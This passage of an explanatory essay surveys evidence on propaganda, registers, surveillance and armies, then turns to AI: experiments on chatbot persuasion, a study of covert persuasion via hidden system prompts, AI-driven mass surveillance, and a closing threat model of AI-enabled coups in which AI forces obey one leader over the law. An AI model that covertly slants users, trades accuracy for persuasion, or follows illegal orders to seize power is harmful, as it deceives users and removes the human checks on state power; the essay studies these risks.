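These findings are closer to Yanagizawa-Drott's than they look. Straus accepts that radio emboldened hardliners and set off a small but significant number of attacks, and Yanagizawa-Drott attributes only a tenth of the perpetrators to radio. If RTLM persuaded a militia leader who then recruited 20 neighbours, the neighbours could truthfully tell an interviewer that radio had not persuaded them.

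The two accounts do conflict on RTLM's range. Straus relied on a technician who told the tribunal that the transmitter on Mount Muhe was weaker than the 100-watt one in Kigali. Yanagizawa-Drott, using data from the Rwandan broadcasting agency, puts the Mount Muhe transmitter at 1,000 watts. If the agency's data are right, RTLM reached more of the country than Straus assumed.

Coverage is also an imperfect measure of listening. The 1991 census found radios in about a third of households in the areas studied, and nobody has village-level figures for who tuned in to RTLM. FIRE, an American free-speech organisation, describes a later article that questions on these grounds whether the broadcasts contributed much. As Good Authority's *Rhetoric and violence in the Rwandan genocide II* points out, an average effect can't disprove Straus's main argument, that radio mattered only amid wider violence.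 The 10% is best read as what RTLM added to a genocide that a government and its militias were already carrying out.

### Broadcasters outside the ruler's control

Father Charles Coughlin, a Catholic priest, broadcast without state backing. In the 1930s about 30 million Americans a week listened to his radio programme, which mixed attacks on bankers and communists with antisemitism and sympathy for fascism. In *Media, Pulpit, and Populist Persuasion*, Wang (2020) again used the effect of terrain on reception, and found that a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure to the programme cut President Franklin Roosevelt's 1936 vote share by about two percentage points.

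According to the American Economic Association's *Research Highlights Podcast*, Coughlin persuaded more than a quarter of his listeners to vote against Roosevelt. Roosevelt still won in a landslide. In the version of the study published in 2021, Wang adds that the effect was larger among Catholics and lasted after Coughlin left the air. Places with more exposure to his broadcasts were more likely to form a branch of the pro-Nazi German-American Bund, and they bought fewer war bonds during the Second World War. Coughlin had this influence in a democracy, where he could not silence Roosevelt, who was also a skilled broadcaster.

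Radio waves also cross borders, so a ruler who controls every domestic station may still have to compete with foreign ones. During the Second World War, the BBC broadcast to Italy under Nazi and fascist rule. Its signals reached Italy by bouncing off the upper atmosphere, and sunspots affect how well signals travel this way. *War of the Waves* (Gagliarducci, Onorato and colleagues, 2020) used monthly changes in sunspot activity to separate the effect of the broadcasts from that of the war.

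"War of the Waves: Radio and Resistance during World War II" found that BBC broadcasts to Nazi-occupied Italy had a strong effect on the intensity of armed resistance. The broadcasts helped resistance groups coordinate but had no lasting effect on whether the wider population opposed the regime. A broadcast that everyone in a resistance network can hear may help them act together even if it changes nobody's mind.

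More surprisingly, West German television appears to have made East Germans more satisfied with life in East Germany and more supportive of its communist regime. Most East Germans could receive it, but people around Dresden, in a valley far from the border, mostly could not. In *Opium for the Masses* (2009), Holger Kern and Jens Hainmueller used this difference and formerly secret East German surveys to estimate the effect. Regional figures for applications to emigrate were consistent with their finding.

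Kern and Hainmueller argue that people watched mainly for entertainment, and that Western films and shows made life under the regime easier to bear. Broadcasts meant to weaken a rival government may therefore have helped keep its citizens content.

In these cases, persuasion depended heavily on who controlled the channel and what the audience already believed or wanted. The same German transmitters reduced the Nazi vote in 1930 and increased it in 1933, and the same propaganda encouraged denunciations in some cities but reduced them in others. Radio gave rulers a real advantage when they could exclude their rivals, but it did not let them persuade people of whatever they liked.

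### How far a chatbot can move people

A chatbot can reply to each person's objections, which no radio station could do. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Some of the researchers work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI. The team told 19 AI models to argue for assigned positions on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position on a 100-point scale before and after discussing it with a model for an average of nine minutes.

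Persuasive chats moved people an average of 9.4 points on a scale of agreement, compared with no persuasive chat. The most persuasive ordinary model, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o from March 2025, moved them nearly 12 points, which doesn't mean that 12% of people changed sides. A chat with GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. A month after participants talked to GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the original effect remained.

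The models were most persuasive when they filled their replies with facts, or what sounded like facts. Instructions to focus on information worked better than instructions to tell stories or appeal to moral values. Giving the models details about the user, such as age, politics and reasons for holding a view, helped surprisingly little, adding less than half a point on average. So far, a chatbot's advantage seems to come much more from holding a conversation than from exploiting a personal profile.

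More persuasive AI was often less accurate. Fact-checking, done mostly by another AI model, rated 81% of all claims as accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use information, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimate that an AI combining the most effective methods would move people by 15.9 points, or by 26.5 points if they disagreed at the start, and that nearly 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

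When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive, so the falsehoods themselves may not be what persuades people. A model that makes 22 claims in a short chat probably just gets more of them wrong, and few people check.

Changing an opinion is easier than getting someone to act on it. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments with 14,779 British adults, using AI models to ask people to sign real petitions on issues such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. They counted a signature only if the person went to a separate website and signed with a name and email address. A chat of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other.

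The methods that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures. Presenting many facts was among the best ways to change people's minds but the worst of eight ways to get them to sign. Opinions changed mainly among people who did not yet support the petition, while signing increased mainly among people who already did. In wartime Italy, too, the BBC seems to have been better at helping existing resisters act than at creating new ones. A ruler or a campaign might therefore gain more by using AI to mobilise supporters than to convert opponents.

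A large weakness of both sets of experiments is that the researchers paid people to talk to the models about politics. The results show what a chatbot can do once someone is listening, but not how many people would listen without being paid. Signing a petition is also easier than joining a party or denouncing a neighbour, so an effect on petition signing may not extend to those acts.

### What an owner can change unseen

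Germans who owned a radio could hear that the news had changed in 1933, and so could foreign journalists. A chatbot's users, however, see only their own conversations. Its owner may be able to read all of them, which would also help the owner find dissenters.

An owner can also change what a chatbot says without replacing any staff or building anything. Before each conversation, the model receives written instructions, called a system prompt, which users normally don't see. Adding a sentence to the prompt can change the answers given to millions of people within minutes. Retraining the model to favour certain views takes longer but leaves no instruction for anyone to find.

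In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began to bring up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about unrelated subjects, such as baseball and sinus treatments (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*). xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt. By the company's account, somebody was able to change what a widely used assistant told the public without proper approval.

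The attempt was so clumsy that users noticed at once. It would have been much harder to catch if the chatbot had raised the subject only when someone asked about South Africa, and had then given slightly more weight to one side. Velez and colleagues set out to test how well such subtle persuasion works.

Researchers built their own chatbot service, with web search and a phone app, for an experiment with 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants first spent four weeks getting used to it. For the next eight weeks, the chatbot secretly argued against some participants' existing views on universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone. It did so only when the conversation offered a natural opening. Others used an ordinary version of the chatbot throughout, and some of these had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

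| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitudes, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in support in an imagined vote | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Typical length of the passages naming basic income | 54 words | 212 words |
| Rise in how biased the chatbot seemed, in standard deviations | 0.12 | 1.28 |

The one-point shift is too small to distinguish from zero, though the shift in attitudes narrowly passes the usual statistical test. The effect was weak partly because the chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations. Of the participants it was meant to persuade, 40% never saw a mention, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings.

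But the rarity of the covert arguments explains only part of the gap. Even among people who received them, Velez and colleagues estimate a shift of 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Participants whose earlier chats offered more openings received more than twice as many covert arguments as those with the fewest, but were no more persuaded. The arguments were probably weak because they were passing remarks in chats about things like household budgets.

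Before the main experiment, the researchers also tried asking participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. In some cases, they had told it to present social media favourably. This slant moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, and an effect of 0.101 remained three weeks later. Slanted answers may therefore be more dangerous when people come to a chatbot to learn about a subject than when the chatbot has to steer them towards it.

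### How many people would have to listen

A message's effect on an election depends on how many people it reaches as well as how far it moves each of them. If an open conversation wins over 21 of every 100 people who start on the other side, an owner would have to hold one with about 14% of all voters, all of them starting on the other side, to match the 2.9 points that radio gave the Nazis in March 1933. If the conversations took place a month before the vote and the effect faded as it did in the British experiments, that share would rise to about a third.

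This comparison is rough, because few Americans have firm views on basic income and people are harder to sway about a party they have supported for years. But it suggests how much work an owner would have to do. Anthropic figures cited by Velez and colleagues show that in the last week of September 2026, shortly before the midterm elections, only about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting. About 6% touched on politics, public policy or social issues of any kind.

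An owner could have its chatbot raise politics more often, but would then risk repeating what happened with Grok. The people who bring up politics themselves are also likely to be the most interested in it, and their opinions tend to be the hardest to change. Still, a shift of one point could decide a close election, and people are using chatbots for more and more of their daily lives.

### Rival assistants and sceptical users

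Users who distrust one assistant can switch to another, though only a handful of companies run the leading ones. In the eight-week experiment, people who had received covert persuasion rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and said they were slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it to a friend. The differences were about an eighth of a point on a five-point scale. These people still trusted the chatbot and messaged it about as much as the other participants did. Because the researchers were paying them to use it, the experiment can't show whether they would otherwise have left.

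Suspicion seems to make people harder to persuade. Velez and colleagues cite Matthew DiGiuseppe and Joshua Robison, who found that language models are less persuasive to people who think the model is politically biased, and Reed Orchinik and David Rand, who found that a brief lesson about AI helps protect people against its political persuasion. An owner with a reputation for meddling would therefore have less influence.

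Outside auditors can also check an assistant by asking it the same questions every week and looking for changes in the answers. An owner's edits to the system prompt can persuade people only if they affect those answers. This kind of check is easier than proving what a newspaper editor intended. It would work less well if the owner slanted the answers only for certain users, because the auditors would have to pose as one of those users.

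Persuasive AI is also hard for a few companies to monopolize. Hackenburg and colleagues took Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download, and added a system that picked the most persuasive of several possible replies. Its persuasive effect rose from about six points to nine, at least equal to that of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a much larger model. They estimate that training a model with ten times as much compute would add only about 1.6 points. A company with the most chips may therefore have only a modest lead in persuasion over a political party or foreign government that uses a cheaper model.

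That gives the public some protection against a single owner, though not against several owners who all lie. This protection also depends on people being free to choose. By the summer of 1933 the Nazis had closed every independent newspaper and banned every other party, so a German who stopped believing the radio had few alternatives. A government that forced all its citizens to use one assistant and blocked the others would remove much of what now limits an owner's influence.

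## Registers, punch cards and facial recognition

A ruler who can't persuade people may try to punish those who resist, but has to find them first. States have counted and listed their subjects for thousands of years, mostly to tax them and raise armies. *The Dark Side of Numbers* (Seltzer and Anderson, 2001) collects ten cases, six of them from the Holocaust, in which officials used population records to help persecute or expel people, or tried to build records that could easily have served that purpose.

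To turn a record into repression, officials must define a category of people, list its members, locate them, and then arrest, deport or kill them. The German occupation of the Netherlands shows how much help each step needed. *Het belang van Jodenregistratie voor de vernietiging van Joden* (Tammes, 2009) reconstructs the process partly from letters between mayors and the State Inspectorate of Population Registers.

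| Step | What happened in the Netherlands | Whose help it needed |
|---|---|---|
| Define | The occupiers counted anyone with at least three Jewish grandparents as a "full Jew", and some people with two | A few officials |
| List | In January 1941 they ordered everyone with a Jewish grandparent to register | Clerks in every municipality, and the people themselves |
| Locate | In 1942 municipalities sent the deportation office up-to-date addresses | Clerks who recorded every move |
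| Act | Officials summoned people for deportation, or police fetched them from home | Police, railway workers and guards |

The occupiers had hoped to compile the list from existing population registers, without involving Jews. J. L. Lentz, who ran the inspectorate, told them this would not work. The cards showed only whether someone belonged to a Jewish congregation, and checking everyone's grandparents would have taken years. So the occupiers ordered people to report themselves, and nearly all of them did. *Surviving the Holocaust* (Tammes, 2017) gives some of the reasons: most people's acquaintances already knew they were Jewish, towns routinely recorded religion, and hardly anyone in early 1941 could foresee the deportations.

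By October 1941 the inspectorate had counted 140,001 "full Jews". Clerks marked these people's cards in the local registers with a J and attached a clip, so that anyone searching could pick them out quickly.

### How punch cards worked

Lentz's office hired a Hollerith machine to count the registration forms. These machines read data from holes punched in paper cards. In Germany, Dehomag, a subsidiary of the American company IBM, supplied them.

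The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum has a copy of the punch card for the German census of 1933. The card has 60 columns, each numbered from 0 to 9, which cover 28 facts about a person, including age, occupation and religion. Under religion, the code for a Jew was 3. Clerks punched holes in the card to record the answers that census workers had collected.

A sorting machine then separated the cards by the holes in a chosen column, and a tabulating machine counted them. To find out how many Jewish tailors lived in a district, a clerk could sort the district's cards by religion, then sort the cards for Jews by occupation. This produced a count, but the police still needed names and current addresses to arrest any of those tailors.

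### Were the lists indispensable?

Some historians consider registration central to the Holocaust. David Luebke and Sybil Milton considered it necessary for rounding up, interning and deporting Jews. In *The Nazi Census*, Aly and Roth trace how the German state developed its censuses and counting machines, and argue that the Germans began to register and count Jews as soon as they occupied a country.

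In *IBM and the Holocaust* (2001), Edwin Black argues that punch cards largely explain why the Germans and their helpers killed 73% of Jews in the Netherlands but about 25% in France. The Dutch used the machines widely. In France, René Carmille, the official in charge of them, never delivered the lists of Jews. Black accepts that the Holocaust would have happened without IBM, but thinks the machines made it faster and more thorough.

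Friedländer (2001), in *Was IBM Good For the Jews?*, objected that the Germans and the French police caught a far higher share of the foreign Jews in France than of the French Jews. Missing punch-card lists should have protected both groups. France also had paper lists, and a police department in Paris kept its register of Jews constantly up to date. The historian David Cesarani added that Black had ignored differences in terrain, the timing of the deportations and the two occupation regimes.

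According to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Locating the Victims*, the Germans found their victims through paper records and local knowledge, such as the membership lists of Jewish communities, tax and police files, and neighbours who pointed people out. About three-quarters of those killed lived in Poland, the Baltic states and the Soviet Union, where census offices had no punch-card machines. The SS used punch cards at the headquarters of the concentration camps from 1942 to keep track of living prisoners and their trades.

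Historians still disagree about how the machines and the census were used in Germany itself. Friedländer thinks that lists made with the machines were probably the basis for deportations from Germany and the territories it annexed. In *Locating the victims* (1997), Kistermann disputes that the authorities used the census results in the Holocaust at all. Gudrun Exner and Peter Schimany doubt that officials used the 1939 census to draw up transport lists in early 1941, because its addresses were out of date, but they think its totals helped officials plan the transports.

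Census totals can help a government find people. After Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, the US Census Bureau produced maps showing how many Japanese Americans lived on each city block, and sent a senior statistician to San Francisco to help with their removal and internment. In 2001, Seltzer and Anderson had no firm proof that the bureau had also handed over names. Even without names, soldiers could use the maps to choose which blocks to search.

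### Testing the claim in 21 places

Tammes compared 21 countries and regions that Germany occupied or that collaborated with it. In some, officials registered Jews before deporting or killing them. In others, they registered only part of the Jewish population, or did so after the killing had begun. In four, they did not register Jews at all.

In three of the four places without registration, at least 90% of Jews were killed, which suggests that registration was not indispensable. Across all 21 places, the share killed rose by an average of 10.6 percentage points with each step away from full registration. If registration made no difference, chance would produce a pattern at least that strong about one time in five. Among the places that registered Jews first, the share killed ranged from 18% in Bulgaria to 92% around Kavala in Greece.

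Most of the more than two million victims in the Baltic states, Ukraine and Belarus were shot in or near their home towns by German killing squads and local helpers. The killers often needed no list, because many Jews lived close together and local police or residents were willing to identify them. Denmark had no list either, but the German plan leaked and resistance groups took about 7,200 of the country's 8,000 Jews to Sweden by boat.

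This refutes the claim that the killers always needed a register, but it is much weaker evidence about whether registers helped them. With only 21 cases, a real effect could easily go unnoticed. The Germans may also have skipped registration where they could kill without it and registered people more carefully where the population was less willing to help, which would hide any benefit from the lists. Tammes points out that the places without full registration were mostly the more antisemitic ones.

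Tammes then compared Dutch municipalities and considers the result a stronger refutation. All of them registered their Jewish residents and none sabotaged the process, yet survival rates varied widely between them. Zeeland, where officials started making lists months before anyone ordered them to, had the highest survival rate of any province.

But this comparison can't show what the Dutch lists contributed, because registration hardly varied between towns. The lists could have been essential everywhere without explaining why results differed from town to town. Measuring their contribution would require some towns that kept no lists.

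Some of Tammes's own evidence suggests that the lists did matter. On the 1941 forms, 18,886 "full Jews" appeared to be married to non-Jews, a group that the Germans later exempted from deportation. The inspectorate found the figure suspicious and made people declare their marriages again. By late November 1942, only about 9,500 had done so. Tammes suggests that thousands more might have qualified for the exemption without the counts.

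Jewish refugees in the Netherlands died at a lower rate than Dutch Jews. Seltzer and Anderson think the best explanation is that refugees avoided registering, which they treat as further evidence that registration mattered. Their explanation seems doubtful. German citizens made up 8.7% of the 77,238 people on a surviving list of Amsterdam's Jews, so thousands of refugees evidently did register. Tammes also cites research on about 100 municipal lists, which found that in larger cities, listed foreign Jews were more likely to survive than listed Dutch Jews. German Jews had more influence over exemptions, and immigrants may have understood the danger sooner.

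Police cooperation probably explains more. All Belgian municipalities helped to register Jews, but 65% of Antwerp's Jews died, compared with 37% of those in Brussels. The Antwerp police were more willing to help round people up, although the city also kept more careful records. In Amsterdam, police chief Sybren Tulp collaborated with the Germans, and his officers used the registered addresses to take thousands of people from their homes at night. About 75% of the city's Jews died. In Rome, the SS officer in charge had two lists of names and a map, but rumours of the raid had spread for days and many people had already fled or hidden.

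A list was most dangerous when it was accurate and the police were willing to act on it, as in Rwanda in 1994. Local offices recorded each resident's ethnicity and sent monthly reports to the capital. Seltzer and Anderson report that the killers used this information to plan and carry out the genocide.

### One informer for every hundred people

A register can record where people live and what religion they were born into, but not what they say to their friends. To find that out, East Germany's Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, recruited ordinary citizens to report on friends, neighbours and colleagues while keeping their normal jobs. In the 1980s these informers made up about 1% of the population. At that rate, a country of 300 million would need three million informers. The Stasi also had about 91,000 full-time staff by 1989.

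Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2019), in *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, estimated how this spying affected people after the regime ended. They could not simply compare heavily and lightly watched places, because the Stasi may have recruited more informers where people were already discontented or poor.

East Germany's central government decided almost everything, but each Stasi district office chose how intensively to spy on its own territory. Two neighbouring counties could therefore have the same laws but very different numbers of informers because a district border ran between them. The researchers compared such counties, and predicted each county's density of informers from the average in the rest of its district. This excluded spying that responded to something peculiar to the county.

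Where the density was one standard deviation higher (a little over a third of the average), people's trust in strangers after reunification was 0.1 standard deviations lower. People there were also less interested in politics and less inclined to vote. Their incomes were 84 euros a month lower, they spent more time unemployed, and fewer were self-employed. Trust fell before the economic losses appeared, which fits the researchers' view that mistrust caused the economic losses, partly by discouraging education.

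The government had drawn the district borders partly for economic reasons, so neighbouring counties might have differed anyway. Lichter and colleagues reply that the process was too chaotic to achieve its aims. They also find larger effects where a border cut through an old province and people on both sides shared a history.

The study measures lasting harm to the people under surveillance, and can't show whether informers kept the regime in power. The informers did not save it in 1989. Software that reads messages might damage friendships less than informers did, since people would have less reason to suspect one another, but it might make them afraid to write anything down.

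### Facial recognition and protest in China

Police once needed officers who knew people by sight to identify them in a crowd. Facial recognition software converts a face on camera into a set of numbers and looks for the closest match in a database. In 2018, a police department in the Chinese province of Heilongjiang signed a contract for a system that would cover at least 30 million people.

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tested whether such systems help a government control unrest. They used a global database of news reports to identify 9,267 episodes of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020, including protests, political demands and threats such as boycotts. They matched these with 2,997,105 government procurement contracts from 2013 to 2019 and with records of 7,837 Chinese firms that make facial recognition software.

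Police bought more facial recognition software after unrest. In a prefecture, an administrative area usually centred on a city, roughly 18 extra incidents of unrest in one quarter (one standard deviation) led to about 0.7 extra contracts in the next (0.2 standard deviations). Police also bought more high-resolution cameras.

Measuring whether the software worked was harder. Police bought it where they expected trouble, so the places with the most facial recognition might also have the most protests, even if the software prevented some. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather as a natural experiment. When people are protesting somewhere in China, a thunderstorm in another city may keep people there from joining in. They used an algorithm to select the combinations of local weather and unrest elsewhere that best predicted local unrest.

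Weather that favoured unrest increased it less where police already had more facial recognition. One standard deviation more facial recognition cut the weather's effect by about a quarter. Where police also had more cameras, the effect fell by half, but cameras without the software made no clear difference. AI that schools, hospitals and other public bodies had bought didn't noticeably reduce unrest either, so the result is less likely to simply reflect wealthier or better-run local governments.

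Police departments hired fewer people in the year after they bought the software, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. This is direct evidence that AI can reduce the number of people a government needs to watch the rest of the population.

Firms benefited as well. Two years after its first police contract in a place with recent unrest, a firm had produced about ten more software products, an increase of 48.6%, and some of these were for commercial customers. Such firms also became more likely to start exporting than firms that had won contracts from other public bodies in similar places. Contracts may help partly by giving firms access to large amounts of police data, which they can use to train products for other buyers. When the government buys tools of control, it therefore also pays for improvements in the technology.

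In MIT News' *How an "AI-tocracy" emerges*, Beraja said the results suggest the technology is "effective in chilling unrest". But Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China owes its political stability mainly to AI, or its success in AI mainly to repression. They infer the political purpose of a contract from its timing, since no contract states it. Because they studied only facial recognition firms, they can't tell whether the spending held back innovation in other fields.

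Another reason for caution is that, unlike the weather, the amount of facial recognition did not vary by accident. Police who bought a lot of it may have been using other methods of control at the same time. The researchers checked for several of these, including police hiring, but could not check for all. The estimate for facial recognition alone is also not statistically significant at the usual 5% level in two of its four versions. The evidence that police responded to unrest by buying AI is stronger than the evidence that the AI prevented further unrest.

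### When software can read everything

Police can use facial recognition to identify who attended a protest, but not to learn what the protesters were complaining about or who persuaded them to go. Someone has to read or listen to find that out, and governments have long been able to collect far more than their staff could read.

If a million people each send 50 messages a day, averaging 20 words, they write a billion words a day. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours gets through 120,000, so the government would need more than 8,000 people to read everything. A language model could do it for about $130 a day at 10 cents per million tokens (word fragments), which is about what some small models cost in 2025.

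Besides cutting costs, replacing those 8,000 readers with a model removes the some leverage they had over the government, since each of them could warn a friend, take a bribe or talk to a journalist. Earlier police forces also had to choose whom to watch before they knew what they would find. With a model, police can collect everything, store it and decide later what to look for.

By 2025 there were signs that governments and their suppliers were trying this. That March, TechCrunch reported on a leaked Chinese dataset of 133,000 examples, made for a language model that would flag politically sensitive posts. The examples included complaints about rural poverty and about police who extorted money from business owners. A keyword filter would miss many such complaints, but a language model can recognise them even when they contain no banned words.

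OpenAI reported in February 2025 that it had banned a group of users who had asked ChatGPT to help fix code for a surveillance tool and write sales pitches for it. The users said the tool scanned social media for protests in Western countries and sent reports to the Chinese security services. OpenAI's models seem to have helped build and market the tool, while other models did the scanning.

Democracies are also interested in AI surveillance. In March 2025 Axios reported that the US State Department planned to use AI to search the social media accounts of tens of thousands of foreign students for apparent support for Hamas, and to cancel visas based on the results. American agencies can also buy personal data, such as phone locations, from commercial brokers without a warrant. Analysts could once study such records for only a few people, whereas AI could combine everyone's. Anthropic's 2026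 dispute with the US Department of War was partly about the use of AI for mass surveillance of Americans.

These reports show what people have built or planned, but not how accurately the systems work or whether they reduce dissent, so the evidence is weaker than for facial recognition in China.

Errors could be a serious limit. Suppose 100 of those million people are organising protests, and a model correctly flags 90 of them but also wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. The police would get a list of about 10,000 names, fewer than one in a hundred of them correct. A police force that has to convince a judge would still need many officers to check the names. A government that doesn't have to could punish all 10,000 people, or let the public know that it is reading their messages and rely on fear.

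AI also weakens the old protection of not recording facts such as people's religion. After the Second World War the Dutch government removed religion from the census and the population register, and Seltzer and Anderson describe not collecting such facts as the ultimate safeguard. But a model can often guess someone's religion or politics from what they write and buy. A government could then draw up a list without asking anyone to register, so people would have no chance to refuse.

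### When records expose officials

Records can also be used against the people who keep them. Seltzer and Anderson note that population records have been important evidence in prosecutions for human rights abuses. After the war, Dutch investigators accused the mayor of Hardinxveld of being too eager to draw up lists of Jews. The occupiers understood the risk. *De administratieve verhulling van het lot van vervolgden tijdens de Endlösung*, a study of the Dutch offices that handled the data, describes how these offices first had to record personal details on German orders and later had to destroy or conceal them.

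In the winter of 1989–90, East German protesters occupied Stasi offices to stop the staff from destroying files. Germany later let people read what informers had written about them. Surviving records of the informers also made the study by Lichter and colleagues possible.

Cheap cameras have made this kind of exposure much faster. When George Floyd died in Minneapolis in May 2020, the police first described it as a medical incident. A teenager's phone video showed an officer kneeling on Floyd's neck, and a jury later convicted the officer of murder. AI could similarly help by letting a small newspaper search millions of leaked documents for signs of corruption.

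But the Dutch and East German files exposed officials only after their governments had lost power. The Minneapolis video led to a conviction within a year because the police did not control the only copy, newspapers and websites were free to publish it, and a court was willing to act on it. Where the government owns the cameras, licenses the press and appoints compliant judges, better software for reading records will mostly help the government.

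## Weapons, soldiers and the possibility of an AI-enabled coup

A government that has found its opponents still needs people to arrest or fight them, and weapons change how many people that takes. In the late 19th century, machine guns helped small armies defeat much larger ones. But within twenty years, European governments were drafting millions of men to fight one another. AI could again reduce the number of people needed, perhaps to almost none.

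### Steamboats, quinine and machine guns

The historian Daniel Headrick argued in *The Tools of Empire* (1981) that Europeans conquered so much of Africa and Asia in the 19th century partly because new technology made conquest cheap. Malaria had kept most Europeans out of the African interior. When the merchant Macgregor Laird took steamboats up the Niger in 1832, only nine of the 48 Europeans on the expedition survived. In 1854 William Baikie led a steamboat up the same river, gave his crew quinine to prevent malaria, and brought everyone back alive.

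Steamboats could carry troops and guns upriver. Telegraph cables let governments direct distant wars. A letter from London to India took five to eight months in the 1830s, but by the 1870s a telegram could arrive within a day. The Maxim gun, invented in 1884, fired about 500 rounds a minute.

On 2 September 1898, a British-led army of about 26,000 under Herbert Kitchener fought around 50,000 followers of Sudan's ruler, the Khalifa Abdallahi, at Omdurman. Kitchener had Maxim guns, modern rifles, artillery and gunboats on the Nile. Most of the Khalifa's army had spears, swords or old rifles. About 11,000 of his men died, compared with 48 on Kitchener's side.

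Even so, Kitchener needed a lot of people. He had to build a railway across the desert to supply his army, and about two-thirds of his soldiers were Egyptian or Sudanese. Britain had learned the danger of depending on such troops in 1857, when thousands of Indian soldiers in its Bengal Army mutinied. Afterwards the British raised the proportion of British troops in India and kept nearly all the artillery in British hands, so that if Indian soldiers rebelled again, they would not have the most powerful weapons.

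The advantage that machine guns gave a small force over a large one also disappeared when the larger side could buy the same weapons. At Adwa in 1896, two years before Omdurman, the Ethiopian emperor Menelik II defeated an Italian invasion with an army that had modern rifles and artillery.

### Mass armies, votes and taxes

When both sides had modern weapons, governments needed more soldiers. In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014), Massimiliano Onorato, Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage studied 13 great powers from 1600 to 2000. They found that armies grew in the 19th century, once railways could move and supply them, and shrank in the late 20th century, when missiles and guided bombs could do more of the destruction from a distance.

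A government that needs millions of soldiers has a reason to offer them something. In 1918, after conscripting men who could not vote, Britain gave the vote to nearly all men over 21 and most women over 30, which almost tripled the electorate.

But conscription often brought no such reward. Prussia conscripted men from 1814 but gave richer taxpayers more voting power until 1918. Russia introduced universal conscription in 1874 and had no elected parliament until 1906. About a million Black Americans served in the Second World War, and most of those from the South still could not vote when they came home. Military service probably helped people who were already campaigning for the vote, but it did not reliably win it for them.

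The evidence that conscription led to redistribution is better. *Taxing the Rich* (Scheve and Stasavage, 2016) compared 20 countries over two centuries and found that governments taxed the rich much more heavily when they raised mass armies, especially in the two world wars. The United States raised its top income tax rate from 7% in 1915 to 77% in 1918. Countries that stayed out of the First World War raised theirs much less. Giving more people the vote had little effect on these rates by itself.

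Scheve and Stasavage attribute this to people's sense of fairness. Many people thought that if poor families had to send their sons to fight, the rich should at least pay for the war. Campaigners called this the "conscription of wealth". Governments also needed the money, but that doesn't explain the steep rise in taxes on the rich as well as it explains why taxes rose at all. If Scheve and Stasavage are right, a state that can fight without mass armies loses one of its strongest reasons for taxing the rich on everyone else's behalf.

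### Why soldiers watch one another

Soldiers can also overthrow a government, or refuse to protect it. In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh studied coup attempts around the world from 1950 to 2000 and interviewed people involved in coups in Ghana. He argues that a coup's outcome depends mainly on what soldiers expect other soldiers to do. Officers may care who governs, but most care more about not fighting other soldiers and not ending up on the losing side.

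Commanders' expectations about whether a coup will succeed can determine whether they join it. Suppose a commander loses 10 points for ending up on the losing side and gains 4 for standing by the elected government. If the coup has a probability *p* of succeeding, the commander loses an average of 10(1 − *p*) points by joining and 10*p* − 4 by resisting, so joining is better when *p* is above 0.7. For a commander who instead gains 4 points from backing the coup, joining is better when *p* is above 0.3. If everyone puts the chance between 0.3 and 0.7, each commander follows their own preference. A convincing announcement that the coup has already won can raise their estimates above 0.7 and bring in even those who oppose it.

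This is why plotters often rush to seize a radio or television station. It also helps explain why established democracies rarely have coups. According to *AI-enabled coups*, soldiers there are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.

Soldiers' refusal to attack brought down Ferdinand Marcos, the president of the Philippines, in February 1986. After Marcos claimed victory in a fraudulent election, his defence minister and a senior general rebelled and took refuge with a few hundred soldiers in two military camps in Manila. A Catholic radio station called for help, and huge crowds blocked the road. Marines in armoured vehicles stopped rather than drive through them. The next day, a marine colonel who had artillery aimed at one of the camps put off repeated orders to fire. A helicopter unit landed at that camp and joined the rebels. Marcos fled the country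 on 25 February.

One officer's refusal may achieve nothing if others obey. In May 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The army replaced him, he went to prison, and other commanders carried out the orders. In Manila, by contrast, soldiers could see and hear others refusing, which made it safer for them to refuse too.

### AI forces loyal to one leader

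In an AI-enabled coup, plotters seize state power by using AI systems to do work that once required many human supporters. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-enabled coups* that this could happen even in an established democracy. They think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and leaders of organisations that build the most capable AI models.

The AI they have in mind would outperform the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking. It could also control robots that do everything a soldier does. AI fell far short of this when they published the argument in April 2025, but they thought it could plausibly get there within five or ten years.

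The simplest route to an AI-enabled coup is for a leader to replace soldiers with machines that obey one person. The military would need enough of these machines in the right places, but far fewer than a whole army. Past coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. The machines would also have to follow illegal orders from the leader.

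Military AI could come to obey a president over the law without anyone planning a coup. A president who is formally commander-in-chief has an obvious argument for making military AI obey presidential orders. If engineers trained the machines to follow both the president and the law but never settled which came first, a president might be able to use them illegally. A war or the threat of one could make the military deploy them before anyone resolved this.

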